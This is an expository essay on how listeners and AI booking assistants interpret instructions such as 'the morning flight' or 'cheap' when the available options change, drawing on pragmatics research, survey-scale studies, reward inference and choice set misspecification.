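Sikos and colleagues call these results mixed, because most people who heard "circle" chose the more eye-catching blue circle. But in both rows people moved further towards the green circle than either model predicts. That looks like pragmatic reasoning, unless the bets on an unknown word are a poor measure of what people expect when they know the word.

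Each person in these experiments saw one set of objects, heard one word and never met the speaker, so they had little reason to think hard about the speaker. The flip from 0.6 to 0.4 is best taken as a prediction of the model and a possible behaviour of software built on it. It is not established that ordinary listeners respond to a swap this way.

### Cheap, big and frequent

The meaning of some words, such as "cheap", depends more directly on the options. An expensive bicycle can cost less than a cheap car, because people judge each against others of its kind. Linguists call the set of things used for comparison the *comparison class*. "Cheap" means roughly "below some price", and the comparison class helps to determine that price.

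The three flights on the traveller's first page cost $210, $150 and $130, an average of $163. Suppose, crudely, that a flight is cheap if it costs less than the average on the page. The $150 and $130 flights then count as cheap. If the search also returns flights at $60, $70 and $80, the average falls to $117 and those two flights no longer count as cheap, though their fares haven't changed.

The page may be the wrong comparison class, however. The traveller could mean cheap for that route, or cheap compared with what they usually pay, and then three more results don't change which fares count as cheap. The comparison class also determines whether any option satisfies the instruction. If a traveller who asks for "a cheap hotel in Zurich" means cheap for Zurich, some hotel will nearly always qualify. If they mean cheap by the standards of their home town, perhaps none will, and an assistant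 that assumes the first meaning may book a room they can't afford.

Scontras and colleagues discuss models in which a listener estimates the cut-off for a word like "cheap" along with what the speaker means. If the cut-off were very low, the word would fit almost nothing and speakers would seldom use it, while if it were very high, the word would fit nearly everything and the listener would learn little from it. The listener therefore settles on a value in between, based on the prices they consider normal. An assistant that learned normal prices from last year's fares could apply the wrong cut-off even if it knew that the traveller meant "cheap for this route".

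Frequency words work the same way. Pepper and Prytulak found in 1974 that people take "frequent" to mean a higher number for shootings in Hollywood Westerns than for earthquakes in California. Even the use of colour words depends on the options. In a game described in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), a speaker had to pick out one of three colour patches. The speaker called a patch "blue" when that word helped distinguish it from the other two, though most people would call the same patch purple on its own.

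### Answers that change the question

Survey researchers have found that the answers offered can change how people understand a question. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1988), in *The range of response alternatives may determine the meaning of the question*, asked 85 adults how often they felt "really annoyed". One group chose from answers ranging from less than once a year to more than once every three months, and the other from answers ranging from less than twice a week to several times a day. When they were asked afterwards for an example of something annoying, the first group described more extreme situations. They had apparently concluded that the researchers meant rare and serious annoyances, while the second group thought of everyday ones.

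Another possible explanation is memory. The first set of answers covers a longer period, and serious incidents are rarer and easier to remember, so people looking back over a year may recall more of them. Winkielman, Knäuper and Schwarz (1998), in *Looking Back at Anger*, tested this by asking students how often they got angry in a typical week or a typical year. They varied the period in the question but not the answer scale, so their results are only indirect evidence about the 1988 finding.

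In one experiment, some of the 97 students read a definition of anger that covered everything from waiting in a long checkout line to losing important documents. Judges rated the severity of the students' examples from 1 to 5. Without the definition, the averages were 3.11 for the week question and 3.81 for the year question. With it, they were 3.28 and 3.25. If memory were the whole explanation, the year question should have produced more severe examples with or without the definition. Students seem to have used the period to work out what "angry" meant only when they had no definition.

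In another experiment, 90 students reported how many angry episodes they had had in the past week and in the past year, with the questions in either order. Students who began with the week reported an average of 4.16 episodes for that week. Those who began with the year reported only 2.24, presumably because they were still counting only serious episodes. Reports for the year averaged 133 when the week question came first and 91 when it came second. So people kept their first reading of "angry" after the period changed. The pragmatic listener in the blue-square example doesn't carry over earlier readings, since it recalculates from whatever objects are present.

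The best replication evidence is for a related effect. In a 1985 study, Schwarz and other colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. On one version of the scale, the lowest answer was half an hour or less and the highest was anything above two and a half hours. On the other, the lowest answer already covered everything up to two and a half hours. More people reported watching over two and a half hours when the scale had higher values. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) tested this effect and 12 others in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. The combined effect was 0.49 standard deviations, against 0.50 in the original study. This establishes that the range of answers influences what people report. But the usual explanation is that people assume the middle of the scale is normal and judge their own viewing against it. They needn't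 have understood "watching television" differently, so the claim that options change a question's meaning still rests on smaller studies.

*Rating Scales*, by Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues, describes a study in which a representative sample of German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the lowest six. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13% did. A natural explanation is that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was paired with 0, and outright failure when it was paired with −5.

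Survey respondents have good reason to look for meaning in the answer options, because the person who wrote the question also chose them. An assistant usually has no such reason. If a search engine supplies a list of flights that the traveller hadn't seen when giving the instruction, the list contains no information about what the traveller meant by "cheap" or "early", so the assistant isn't justified in using it to interpret those words.

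### Which alternatives count

Pragmatic listeners need two kinds of alternatives: the other things a speaker might have meant and the other words they might have used. In most experiments the researcher supplies both. Outside the laboratory, listeners aren't given either set, and theorists disagree about which alternatives each should include.

The simplest method is for listeners to consider every option they can see. This works when both people see the same things, but can go wrong when they don't. In the experiment with the hidden roll of tape, listeners who considered everything on their own side of the grid had two tapes to choose between, while the speaker had only one.

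A second answer is to use the alternatives the speaker thought of. In the original blue-square example, suppose the listener believes the speaker never thought of the word "circle". "Blue" is then the only word left for the blue circle, and the probability that "blue" means the blue square drops from 0.6 to 0.33, so the blue circle becomes the more likely meaning. Adding words makes a smaller difference. If the speaker could also have said "blue square" or "blue circle" with no extra effort, the probability is 0.56.

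Listeners seem to take the speaker into account. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) compared children and adults as speakers in a game of this kind, and found that listeners' beliefs about how well the speaker reasons affect how they interpret a message. Reasoning ability is different from vocabulary, but considering either requires the listener to think about the particular speaker and not just the objects.

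The third answer is to use the alternatives the listener can come up with. In 2007 the linguist Roni Katzir suggested that the alternatives to an expression are those formed by deleting or replacing its parts, so "circle" is an alternative to "blue" but the longer "blue square" isn't. According to *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026), such theories have not produced computer models that can handle open-ended language, because sensible alternatives depend on so much knowledge of the world. Researchers therefore write the alternatives by hand or, more rarely, ask people for them.

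Tsvilodub and colleagues had language models generate the alternatives instead. Their system combines "proposers", which suggest candidate expressions or meanings, "evaluators", which judge them, and "selectors", which apply fixed rules to the judgments. In the first of three case studies, the task was to describe a target so that a listener could distinguish it from the other items. Language models proposed descriptions and judged whether each was true of the target and of each of the other items. The program scored a description by the share of other items it ruled out. If no description ruled out all of them, the program took the best ones, asked the proposer to add a detail about the target, and tried again, up to five times.

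The other two case studies dealt with interpretation. One concerned hearers who infer from an unusual phrase that the situation is unusual too. For example, if a speaker says that someone "caused the car to stop", the person probably didn't just use the brake. The other required the system to explain why a speaker seemed to break one of Grice's maxims. The systems were accurate and often did better than simpler baselines. Proposers reliably suggested useful alternatives. Evaluators were weaker, though their intuitive judgments were better than their theoretical or formal ones.

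This makes the third answer practical, but the alternatives a model generates may not be the ones the speaker considered. The equation gives some reason to favour the second answer, because $P_S(u \mid o)$ is the probability that this speaker would choose these words, and that depends on what the speaker saw and thought of. Visible and generated alternatives are then useful mainly as estimates of the speaker's. But a speaker's thoughts are private, and often even the speaker couldn't list what they considered, so an assistant may have to make do with an estimate. It can at least record what was on the page when the user gave the instruction, which is better evidence of the user's alternatives than anything it could generate later.

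The options at execution matter separately, because they determine which of the things the speaker might have meant the assistant can choose. In the swapped set, a careful listener would use the green square to decide that "blue" probably meant the blue square, then check that the blue square was still there.

### Vision-language models as listeners

Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, tested how well models interpret descriptions with and without the conversation that led up to them. They used material from ten earlier games in which a group saw twelve tangrams (abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes) and one player described each in turn for the others to identify. Each group went through all twelve figures six times and, over the rounds, settled on short names that could be hard for an outsider to follow.

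Tan and colleagues gave transcripts of these games to four open models, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Kimi families. Each model saw the twelve figures, some earlier exchanges and a new description. The researchers varied which earlier exchanges the models saw. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct figure, so random guessing would score 0.083. People who had not played the original games did the same task, with roughly 90 to 110 in each of four conditions.

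| Earlier exchanges shown | Models' score |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly above 0.083 |
| From other games | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| From the same game, without those about the tested figure | Low |
| From the same game, including the tested figure | Rising to about 0.8 |

People did much better than the models at the start, before they had much history to draw on. When the exchanges came from a random mixture of games, people's accuracy was fairly high from the first round and stayed level. The models caught up quickly when they could see the right history, but they needed examples of the figure in question, since knowing what a group called the other eleven figures didn't help much. Gemma was the best model in most conditions. Qwen got much worse in later rounds, possibly because the transcripts had become too long for it.

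The models also had difficulty with different descriptions than people did. When both models and people read a game in its original order, the correlation between a model's score and people's accuracy on the same description was between 0.10 and 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group. The models had one advantage in this comparison, because their transcripts included the correct answer to every earlier description, while people learned only whether their own choice had been right.

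All four are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The twelve figures also stayed the same throughout, so a model could score well by reusing earlier pairings of names and figures. The design therefore didn't test the case that matters most for instructions carried out later, where a model has to work out what a description meant from the other figures present when the speaker wrote it, and detect that some of those figures have since gone.

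## What an instruction reveals about the goal behind it

The pragmatic listener works out which object a speaker means. An assistant that has to book the speaker's next trip also needs to know why they wanted that object, and the first booking didn't show whether they care about mornings or about connections. *Reward inference* methods treat a person's choices, including their choice of words, as evidence about their reward function, which represents what they want. How much a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen.

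### A choice and its alternatives

Even small children seem to take the alternatives into account. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment by Kushnir and others in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys. When the box held only the kind of toy the puppet took, children picked that toy 0.96 times out of 2 on average. They picked it 1.29 times when it made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up only 18%. The puppet did the same thing in every version, so the children must have been responding to the other toys it could have taken.

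Lucas and colleagues explain these results with a model that economists use to predict which cars and telephone services people will buy. Under this model, a choice from a box of identical toys reveals nothing, so children should then pick at random, which would give 0.67. The children's result of 0.96 was a little higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps they thought that Squirrel could have taken nothing. When Lucas and colleagues added one unseen option to the model, its predictions came closer to the children's answers. A similar model fit adults' judgments in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), where participants ranked 47 observed choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item.

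Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many ways of learning from people fit the same pattern. The system assumes that the person chose from a set of options, the choice set $C$. A *grounding function* $\psi$ links each option to what the system would do if the person chose it, because a reward function can score an outcome but not a sentence or the press of a button. When somebody switches a robot off, for example, the choice set contains "switch it off" and "leave it alone". The grounding function links the first to the robot staying where it is and the second to the robot carrying on. The robot can conclude that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do.

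People choose better options more often, but not always. If $r$ is the reward function, the probability of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The probability rises exponentially with the reward. The number $\beta$ is a rationality parameter like the pragmatic listener's $\alpha$: the higher it is, the more reliably the person picks the best option. The system then updates $P(r)$, its earlier belief in each reward function, in the same way as the pragmatic listener:

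$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

Suppose the traveller had simply clicked on the $210 nonstop. In the table of values for the first trip, the connection-hater values each of the three flights at exactly $100 less than the early riser does. Only the differences between options affect the formula, and those are the same for both travellers, so the click would leave the assistant's odds unchanged, whatever the value of $\beta$. A click on the second page would be much more revealing, because there the early riser prefers the morning flight by $100 and the connection-hater prefers the afternoon one by $200.

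### What the wording adds

The traveller said "the morning flight" instead of clicking on it, and so chose words as well as a flight. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to words. The choice set becomes the instructions the person might have given, and the grounding function links each instruction to the behaviours that literally fit it. A robot that never moves would satisfy "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would presumably have said "Stay still". The researchers note that for language, their formula is equivalent to the pragmatic-listener model.

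Lin and colleagues point out that people word requests for two purposes at once. They want the right thing done now, and they may also want the listener to learn what they like. If $O$ is the set of flights on offer and $u$ the words, the model is

$$P(u \mid r, O) = w\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid r, O) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid r)$$

$P_{\text{action}}$ describes a speaker who finds the best flight on the page and chooses words that will get a listener to book it. $P_{\text{reward}}$ describes a speaker who just says what they like, so $O$ doesn't appear in it. The weight $w$ is the speaker's "nearsightedness". At $w = 1$, the speaker cares only about the booking at hand.

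Suppose the traveller's goal is equally likely to be a morning departure or a nonstop flight, and the traveller can say only "morning" or "nonstop". Both goals lead to the $210 flight, and either word identifies it. A traveller who only wants that flight booked is equally likely to use either word, but one who is describing a preference will name the real goal.

| Goal | Chance of "morning" if only booking | Chance of "morning" if only describing | Half of each |
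|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Nonstop | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

If the traveller cares only about getting the booking, hearing "morning" leaves the two goals equally likely. If the traveller puts half the weight on describing the preference, the probability of the morning goal rises to (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/4) = 0.75. In general, the probability is $1 - w/2$, where $w$ is the weight on the booking. Adding a third phrase that describes neither goal, such as "the $210 flight", raises the figure from 0.75 to 0.8, because a nearsighted speaker, who cares only about the booking, would then be less likely to say "morning".

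This difference can change the next booking. Suppose the early riser has the morning goal and the connection-hater has the nonstop goal. At even odds, the assistant should book the afternoon nonstop, which is better by $50 on average. If the probability of the morning goal is 0.75, it should book the morning flight, which is better by 0.75 × $100 − 0.25 × $200 = $25. The two flights are equally good when that probability is 2/3, which is also when $w$ is 2/3. So the right booking depends on how far the traveller was trying to explain a preference, and the assistant has little evidence for estimating that.

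It may be safer to assume that the traveller was explaining very little. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Milli and Dragan compared a learning system that assumes a person is trying to teach it when they are only doing the task with one that assumes a person is only doing the task when they are trying to teach. The first mistake always led to worse performance. An assistant that treats a casual "morning" as a statement of principle is making a similar mistake, though Milli and Dragan weren't studying requests for flights.

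### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues tested their model on 2,568 utterances from 813 games between paid online workers. The customer in each game had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of eight flight features. Over six rounds, the assistant could either guess which of three flights the customer wanted or ask for a description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and each request for a description lost 20. Customers could therefore earn more points by saying things that would still help in later rounds.

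The researchers set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for testing. Their models read what the customer had said and the flights on offer at the time. They then predicted the customer's favourite in 1,000 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct on new sets |
|---|---|
| Learns only from the flight the words refer to ($w = 1$) | 52.8% |
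| Learns only from the words as a description ($w = 0$) | 57.8% |
| Uses both ($w = 0.5$) | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |
| Uses whichever of the first two models is better in each round | 62.9% |

The wording clearly contains information that the choice of flight doesn't, and a model that ignores it does worst. Using both sources was only 1.3 points better than using the description alone, although the difference was statistically significant. The last model in the table has an unfair advantage because it uses whichever reading turns out, in hindsight, to work better. Its score suggests that an assistant would gain from telling the two kinds of utterance apart. Some are easy to classify, such as "i would never fly with delta and american!", but others are not. Lin and colleagues ask whether someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue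 flight" likes JetBlue or is just using the name to identify the flight.

Wording helped most at the start, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences. The choice of flight became more useful later, because people keep mentioning the same preferences, while each new choice carries information about all eight features. Misidentifying the current flight also makes the model's inferences about the goal less accurate. The component that matched words to flights was right 74% of the time, and when the researchers discarded the rounds it got wrong, the combined model's lead over the description-only model grew to six points after six observations.

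These figures probably overstate how much people reveal in everyday requests. The test games came from the pairs who communicated best, and the scoring rewarded customers for thinking ahead. Someone ordering a single ticket has less reason to explain themselves, so their $w$ is presumably closer to 1.

### Language models as learners

A later version of the game tested whether language models can learn a customer's preferences from choices alone. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated 624 customers with different preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the customer had chosen. For comparison, they built a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, starting from the assumption that all 624 customers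 were equally likely.

The program's recommendations improved with every round, but most of the language models improved little after the first. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much, and neither did running 30 rounds instead of five, but fine-tuning did. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on the program's recommendations, including its early wrong guesses, and this worked better than training them on the correct answers. The trained models matched the program's recommendations about 80% of the time. They also improved at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products.

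The researchers then had 500 people state their preferences and choose flights. Every system did worse with them than with the simulated customers, because people's choices didn't always match what they had said they wanted. The untrained models did well from the first round but didn't improve after that. Qiu and colleagues think these models relied on what most people like, such as low fares. An assistant that did this would serve a typical traveller well but would be slow to notice when someone's preferences were unusual.

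The models in that study, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, are now old, and more recent work suggests that reasoning helps newer ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models from several families and release years updated their beliefs inaccurately when they answered without reasoning, and that reasoning helped substantially in a game of twenty questions. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined three versions of one of Qiu's small models, Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time and the version trained on correct answers 69%, while the untrained version was close to chance. They also estimated each version's beliefs about the customer from its internal activity, and found that the version trained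 on correct answers held more information about the customer than its recommendations used.

In all these flight games, the model saw the same three flights as the customer. The games therefore measure how well a system learns from a choice when it knows the alternatives. They don't test what it would infer if it were wrong about them.

### When the system is wrong about the options

Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may get the choice set wrong when nobody has written it down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines this risk with the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack that contains more. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging,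 high prices and fewer peanuts.

To apply the formula, suppose the shopper is equally likely to care about packaging or value, the pack that suits the shopper is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If the flashy pack was the only option, either kind of shopper would have bought it with probability 1, so the probability that the shopper likes flashy packaging stays at 0.5. If the robot assumes there were two options, it calculates that a shopper who likes flashy packaging would buy the flashy pack with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.73$, and one who wants value would buy it with probability 0.27. It becomes 73% sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging. If the shopper keeps overlooking the cheap pack, the robot's unwarranted confidence rises to 95% after three purchases and 99% after five.

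An assistant could make the same mistake about the traveller. Suppose it later searches more airlines for the first trip, finds an afternoon nonstop at $150, and assumes the traveller saw that flight too. Someone who hates connections would have taken it and saved $60, while an early riser would still have paid for the morning flight. If the assistant also assumes that people always choose their best option, as Lin and colleagues did in their tests, it will be certain the traveller is an early riser. A traveller who hates connections but never saw the afternoon flight will then get a flight with two stops on the next trip. The assistant would have done better to consider only the three flights on the original page, which didn't show which of the two preferences the traveller had.

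Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into five classes by how the assumed set differs from the real one and whether the best option was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person chooses something missing from the assumed set, because the system would detect that immediately and could fall back on a safe behaviour.

| Class | What the system assumes | Best option is in | Tendency | Average regret |
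|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fewer options than the person had | Both sets | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | More options than the person had | Both sets | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some real options missing, some false ones added | Both sets | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | More options than the person had | Assumed set only | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some real options missing, some false ones added | Assumed set only | Varied | 2.059 |

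There is no class B1, because a system that assumes fewer options can't have included one the person lacked. The peanut shopper belongs to class B2 if they wanted value, because the better pack existed only among the options the robot assumed.

The numbers come from simulations in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person chose a route from the top left corner towards a goal in the bottom right. Some squares contained lava, and every step carried a penalty. The learning system knew how much reaching the goal was worth but had to infer the weights for lava and for time. It did this once with the person's real set of routes and once with a wrong set, then planned its own route from each result. *Regret* is how much worse the second route was than the first by the person's true standards. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets in each grid, giving 24 cases.

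Negative regret means that the wrong assumption helped. For example, a robot that wrongly assumes the shopper saw both packs will be closer to the truth if the shopper likes flashy packaging. In classes A1 and A2, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Suppose the person would make the same choice from set X as from set Y, and let $R(X)$ be the reward a system earns after assuming X. If the real set is X and the system assumes Y, the regret is $R(X) - R(Y)$. If the real set is Y and the system assumes X, it is $R(Y) - R(X)$. When both situations are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

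This result holds only if systems overestimate people's options exactly as often as they underestimate them. Booking assistants, which can search more flights than anyone will read through, probably overestimate far more often. When the best option is one the person didn't have, their choice usually changes with the set of options, so the proof no longer applies.

### Learning the opposite of the truth

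Class B3 did by far the most damage. Its worst case had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst case in B2. In one example, the person had only two routes to choose from, both of them long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The system's assumed set left out the worse route and included shorter routes with less lava. The person's route was therefore the worst one in the assumed set, and the system concluded that the person liked lava and long walks. (The average of 2.059 depends on a few disasters like this. The median regret was zero in every class, so the errors often made no difference to the route.)

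The same reversal can occur with flights. Suppose a traveller who dislikes stops sees only a two-stop and a three-stop flight, both at the same fare, and chooses the two-stop flight. The assistant thinks it equally likely that each stop is worth −1 or +1 to the traveller, and $\beta$ is 1. What the assistant learns from this choice depends on which flights it believes the traveller saw.

| Flights the assistant assumes | Probability that the traveller dislikes stops |
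|---|---|
| Two stops, three stops (correct) | 73% |
| Two stops only | 50% |
| Three, two, one and no stops | 27% |
| Two stops, one stop | 27% |
| Two, one and no stops | 12% |

If the assistant's list of options includes better flights that the traveller never saw, the choice looks like a preference for stops. If the list also leaves out the three-stop flight, the assistant loses the only evidence against this and becomes 88% sure that the traveller likes stops, when in fact the traveller dislikes them.

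This can happen even when the set of routes the person considers isn't random. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, as most people would on hearing the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The system wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, which produced a regret of 0.666, almost three times the average for B2.

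### Assuming fewer options

Freedman and colleagues suggest that systems should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes it less likely that a real alternative is missing, as in B3. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that most of the coffee spills even on the best attempt. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, it will learn to spill coffee. If it assumes the person could manage only similar or clumsier movements, it can work out that they were trying to keep the cup level.

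The argument rests on two proofs, which assume that people always choose the best option available to them. A system that assumes too many options may become certain of the wrong goal, because some option the person never had would have served the true goal better. A system that assumes too few never rules out the true goal, because the best option in the full set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it. At worst, it assumes the person had only the option they chose, and it learns nothing. Learning nothing is better than becoming certain of the wrong goal, because a system that gives the true goal a probability of zero can never raise it by Bayes' rule, however much evidence it sees later.

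Jonnavittula and Losey also had ten students teach a robot arm three tasks, each made difficult in a different way. Their method takes each demonstration and generates variations the person could easily have produced, by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. It estimated the students' goals more accurately than a method that assumed any movement was possible, and the students rated it higher. Another method also assumed a small set of alternatives, but generated them only by adding small random errors to the demonstrations. It did less well, so a small set wasn't enough if it lacked the right alternatives.

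The two-stop example leads to the same conclusion. An assistant that assumes the traveller chose between a two-stop and a one-stop flight gets the preference backwards, even though it has the right number of options. The proofs don't cover this case, because they require one set of options to contain the other.

They also depend on people choosing perfectly. If people always choose their best option, assuming more alternatives can only make a system more confident, but if they choose imperfectly, it can make the system less confident. Suppose the robot in the peanut example assumes there was a second flashy pack, just as attractive as the first to anyone who likes flashy packaging. Such a shopper might easily have bought that one instead, so the purchase is weaker evidence, and the robot's confidence falls from 73% to 67%. This may partly explain why Freedman and colleagues found overconfidence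 when the assumed set was too small, while Jonnavittula and Losey predicted it when the set was too large. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey's prediction also held in their simulations with imperfect choosers. The two groups also built their sets differently. Freedman and colleagues drew routes at random from those that would be best for somebody, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey modelled people with particular limitations, such as slow reactions.

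For an assistant that searches widely, Jonnavittula and Losey's advice seems the better default, because the most likely error is to assume the traveller saw flights they didn't. But the assistant should leave out only options the person may not have had. It should keep the worse flights that were definitely on the page, because they show that the traveller dislikes stops. The set of options should also be as accurate as possible. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can, in principle, cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model of the person became more accurate.

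Learning people's options by watching what they choose would take too long. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person who can either tilt a cup or tip it over, and who strongly prefers to tilt it ($\beta = 5$). Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen the cup tip over is at most 29%. Recording the booking page is quicker, but the record can't show which flights the traveller noticed.

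## Ways the options can change, and whether the meaning changes too

An assistant with a record of the original booking page can compare the flights the traveller saw with those available now. Many differences are harmless. If the evening flight has sold out and nothing else has changed, "the morning flight" still refers to the nonstop the traveller wanted. The table shows five kinds of change that can cause mistakes.

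| Change | Example | Likely mistake | Can a listener tell from the words alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option also fits the words | "Book the morning flight", and a second morning flight appears | Picking one of the two arbitrarily | Yes, because two flights fit |
| The intended option disappears | The only morning flight sells out | Substituting a flight the traveller doesn't want, or giving up too soon | Yes, unless some other option happens to fit |
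| Two features separate | The morning flight now has two stops, and the nonstop leaves in the afternoon | Getting the feature the traveller named and losing the one they wanted | No |
| The comparison class moves | "Book the cheapest flight", and a wider search finds a $60 fare with a night in an airport | Booking something the traveller would never accept | No |
| An existing option becomes noticeable or reachable | "Get me to Denver as cheaply as you can", and the assistant finds that a ticket to a city beyond Denver costs less, if the traveller gets off at the connection | Doing something the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it | No |

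Many airlines forbid the trick in the last row and may cancel the passenger's return flight. One event can belong to several rows. For example, a new two-stop morning flight is a rival to the old one and also means that morning flights are no longer all nonstop.

### Changes a listener can detect

The last column depends on checking how many options the instruction fits. "The morning flight" should fit exactly one, so if it fits none or several, the assistant knows that something is wrong. If it fits one, the assistant still doesn't know whether the traveller would want that flight.

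How often this check helps depends on the length of the list. Suppose a third of all flights leave in the morning and the assistant faces a completely new list of $n$ flights. The chance that exactly one of them fits is

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{3} \cdot \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{n-1}$$

With three flights, the chance that exactly one fits is 44%, so the assistant gets no warning almost half the time. With ten flights the chance is 9%, and in most of the other cases several flights fit. An assistant that searches widely will therefore usually be warned, provided it treats a second match as a reason to ask instead of taking the first flight on the list.

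"The cheapest flight" never produces a warning, because there is always exactly one cheapest flight, apart from ties. Phrases with "a" or "any" don't produce a warning either, because many things are supposed to fit them.

Names can fail in the same way, although they look safer. In *From the Bottom Up* (1997), the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt discusses an employer who goes away and leaves a housekeeper with orders to buy soup meat every Monday from Store X. The story goes back to a version the jurist Francis Lieber used in 1839. If the store burns down, the housekeeper will notice at once. If the store stays open under new management and the meat gets worse, the name still refers to the same shop, but the employer's reason for choosing it no longer holds. A housekeeper can notice this by remembering the old meat, but not from the wording of the order.

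### Choices that depend on the menu

An added option can also matter when nobody would choose it and the words don't fit it. Economists have often assumed otherwise. If a person picks $x$ from a large set $T$, the usual rule is that they should also pick it from any smaller set $S$ that still contains it:

$$x \in S \subseteq T \ \text{ and } \ C(T) = x \quad \Rightarrow \quad C(S) = x$$

Here $C(T)$ is what the person chooses from $T$. For instance, someone who chooses the nonstop from three flights should still choose it when one of the other two sells out.

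*Internal Consistency of Choice*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1993), gives examples of sensible people who break this rule. A dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket, but politely takes nothing when there is only one. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but may prefer to go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because they have learned something about the host. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

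Both examples carry over to instructions. Suppose the guest sees two apples and asks a friend to bring one over, but somebody else takes an apple first. The remaining apple still fits the request, but a friend who knows the guest's manners will leave it in the basket. A $19 fare on the booking page might suggest to a traveller that the airline charges extra for bags and seats, which could put them off a $130 flight with the same airline that they would otherwise have taken. The formula for reward inference in the previous section can't represent either case because it scores each option separately. This makes the odds of choosing tea over going home the same whatever else the host offers.

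A defender of the economists' rule can reply that Sen has described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so the guest never faced the same option twice. This saves the rule, but if every change in the menu creates new options, no pair of choices can break the rule, and we learn nothing from it about how people choose. To avoid that, the defender has to decide which differences between menus matter, and Sen argued that this requires knowing the guest's manners or values.

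The friend has the same problem, and has to decide whether the guest asked for an apple or for an apple that wasn't the last one. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed three broad answers to such questions.

### The words mean the same thing throughout

On the fixed-meaning view, a change in the options affects only what the words apply to. "The morning flight" means the flight that leaves in the morning, whichever flights are listed, just as "the tallest person in the room" keeps its meaning as people come and go. This explains how an assistant can understand the phrase before seeing any flights. It also gives the traveller and the assistant a fixed meaning to refer back to if they disagree afterwards.

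The view is most plausible when its defenders don't expect too much from literal meaning. In *Interpreting Legal Texts* (2023), the philosopher Scott Soames describes literal meaning as more austere and abstract than people often suppose, and distinguishes it from the complete linguistic content of a text. He calls a case "semantically hard" if the meanings of the relevant texts, together with the nonlegal and nonmoral facts, don't determine the correct outcome. Someone who accepts this can hold that meanings are fixed but often leave the decision open.

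There are also practical reasons to stay close to the words. Greenawalt imagines that the employer has written "Monday" and that the housekeeper thinks it 55% likely to be a slip for "Tuesday". Going on Monday may still be better, because it was the employer's job to write the right day, and employers tend to forgive a helper who took them at their word more readily than one who wrongly corrected them. The words matter even more when several people have to act together. If a basketball coach calls the wrong play and only one player realises it, that player should still follow the call, because everyone else will.

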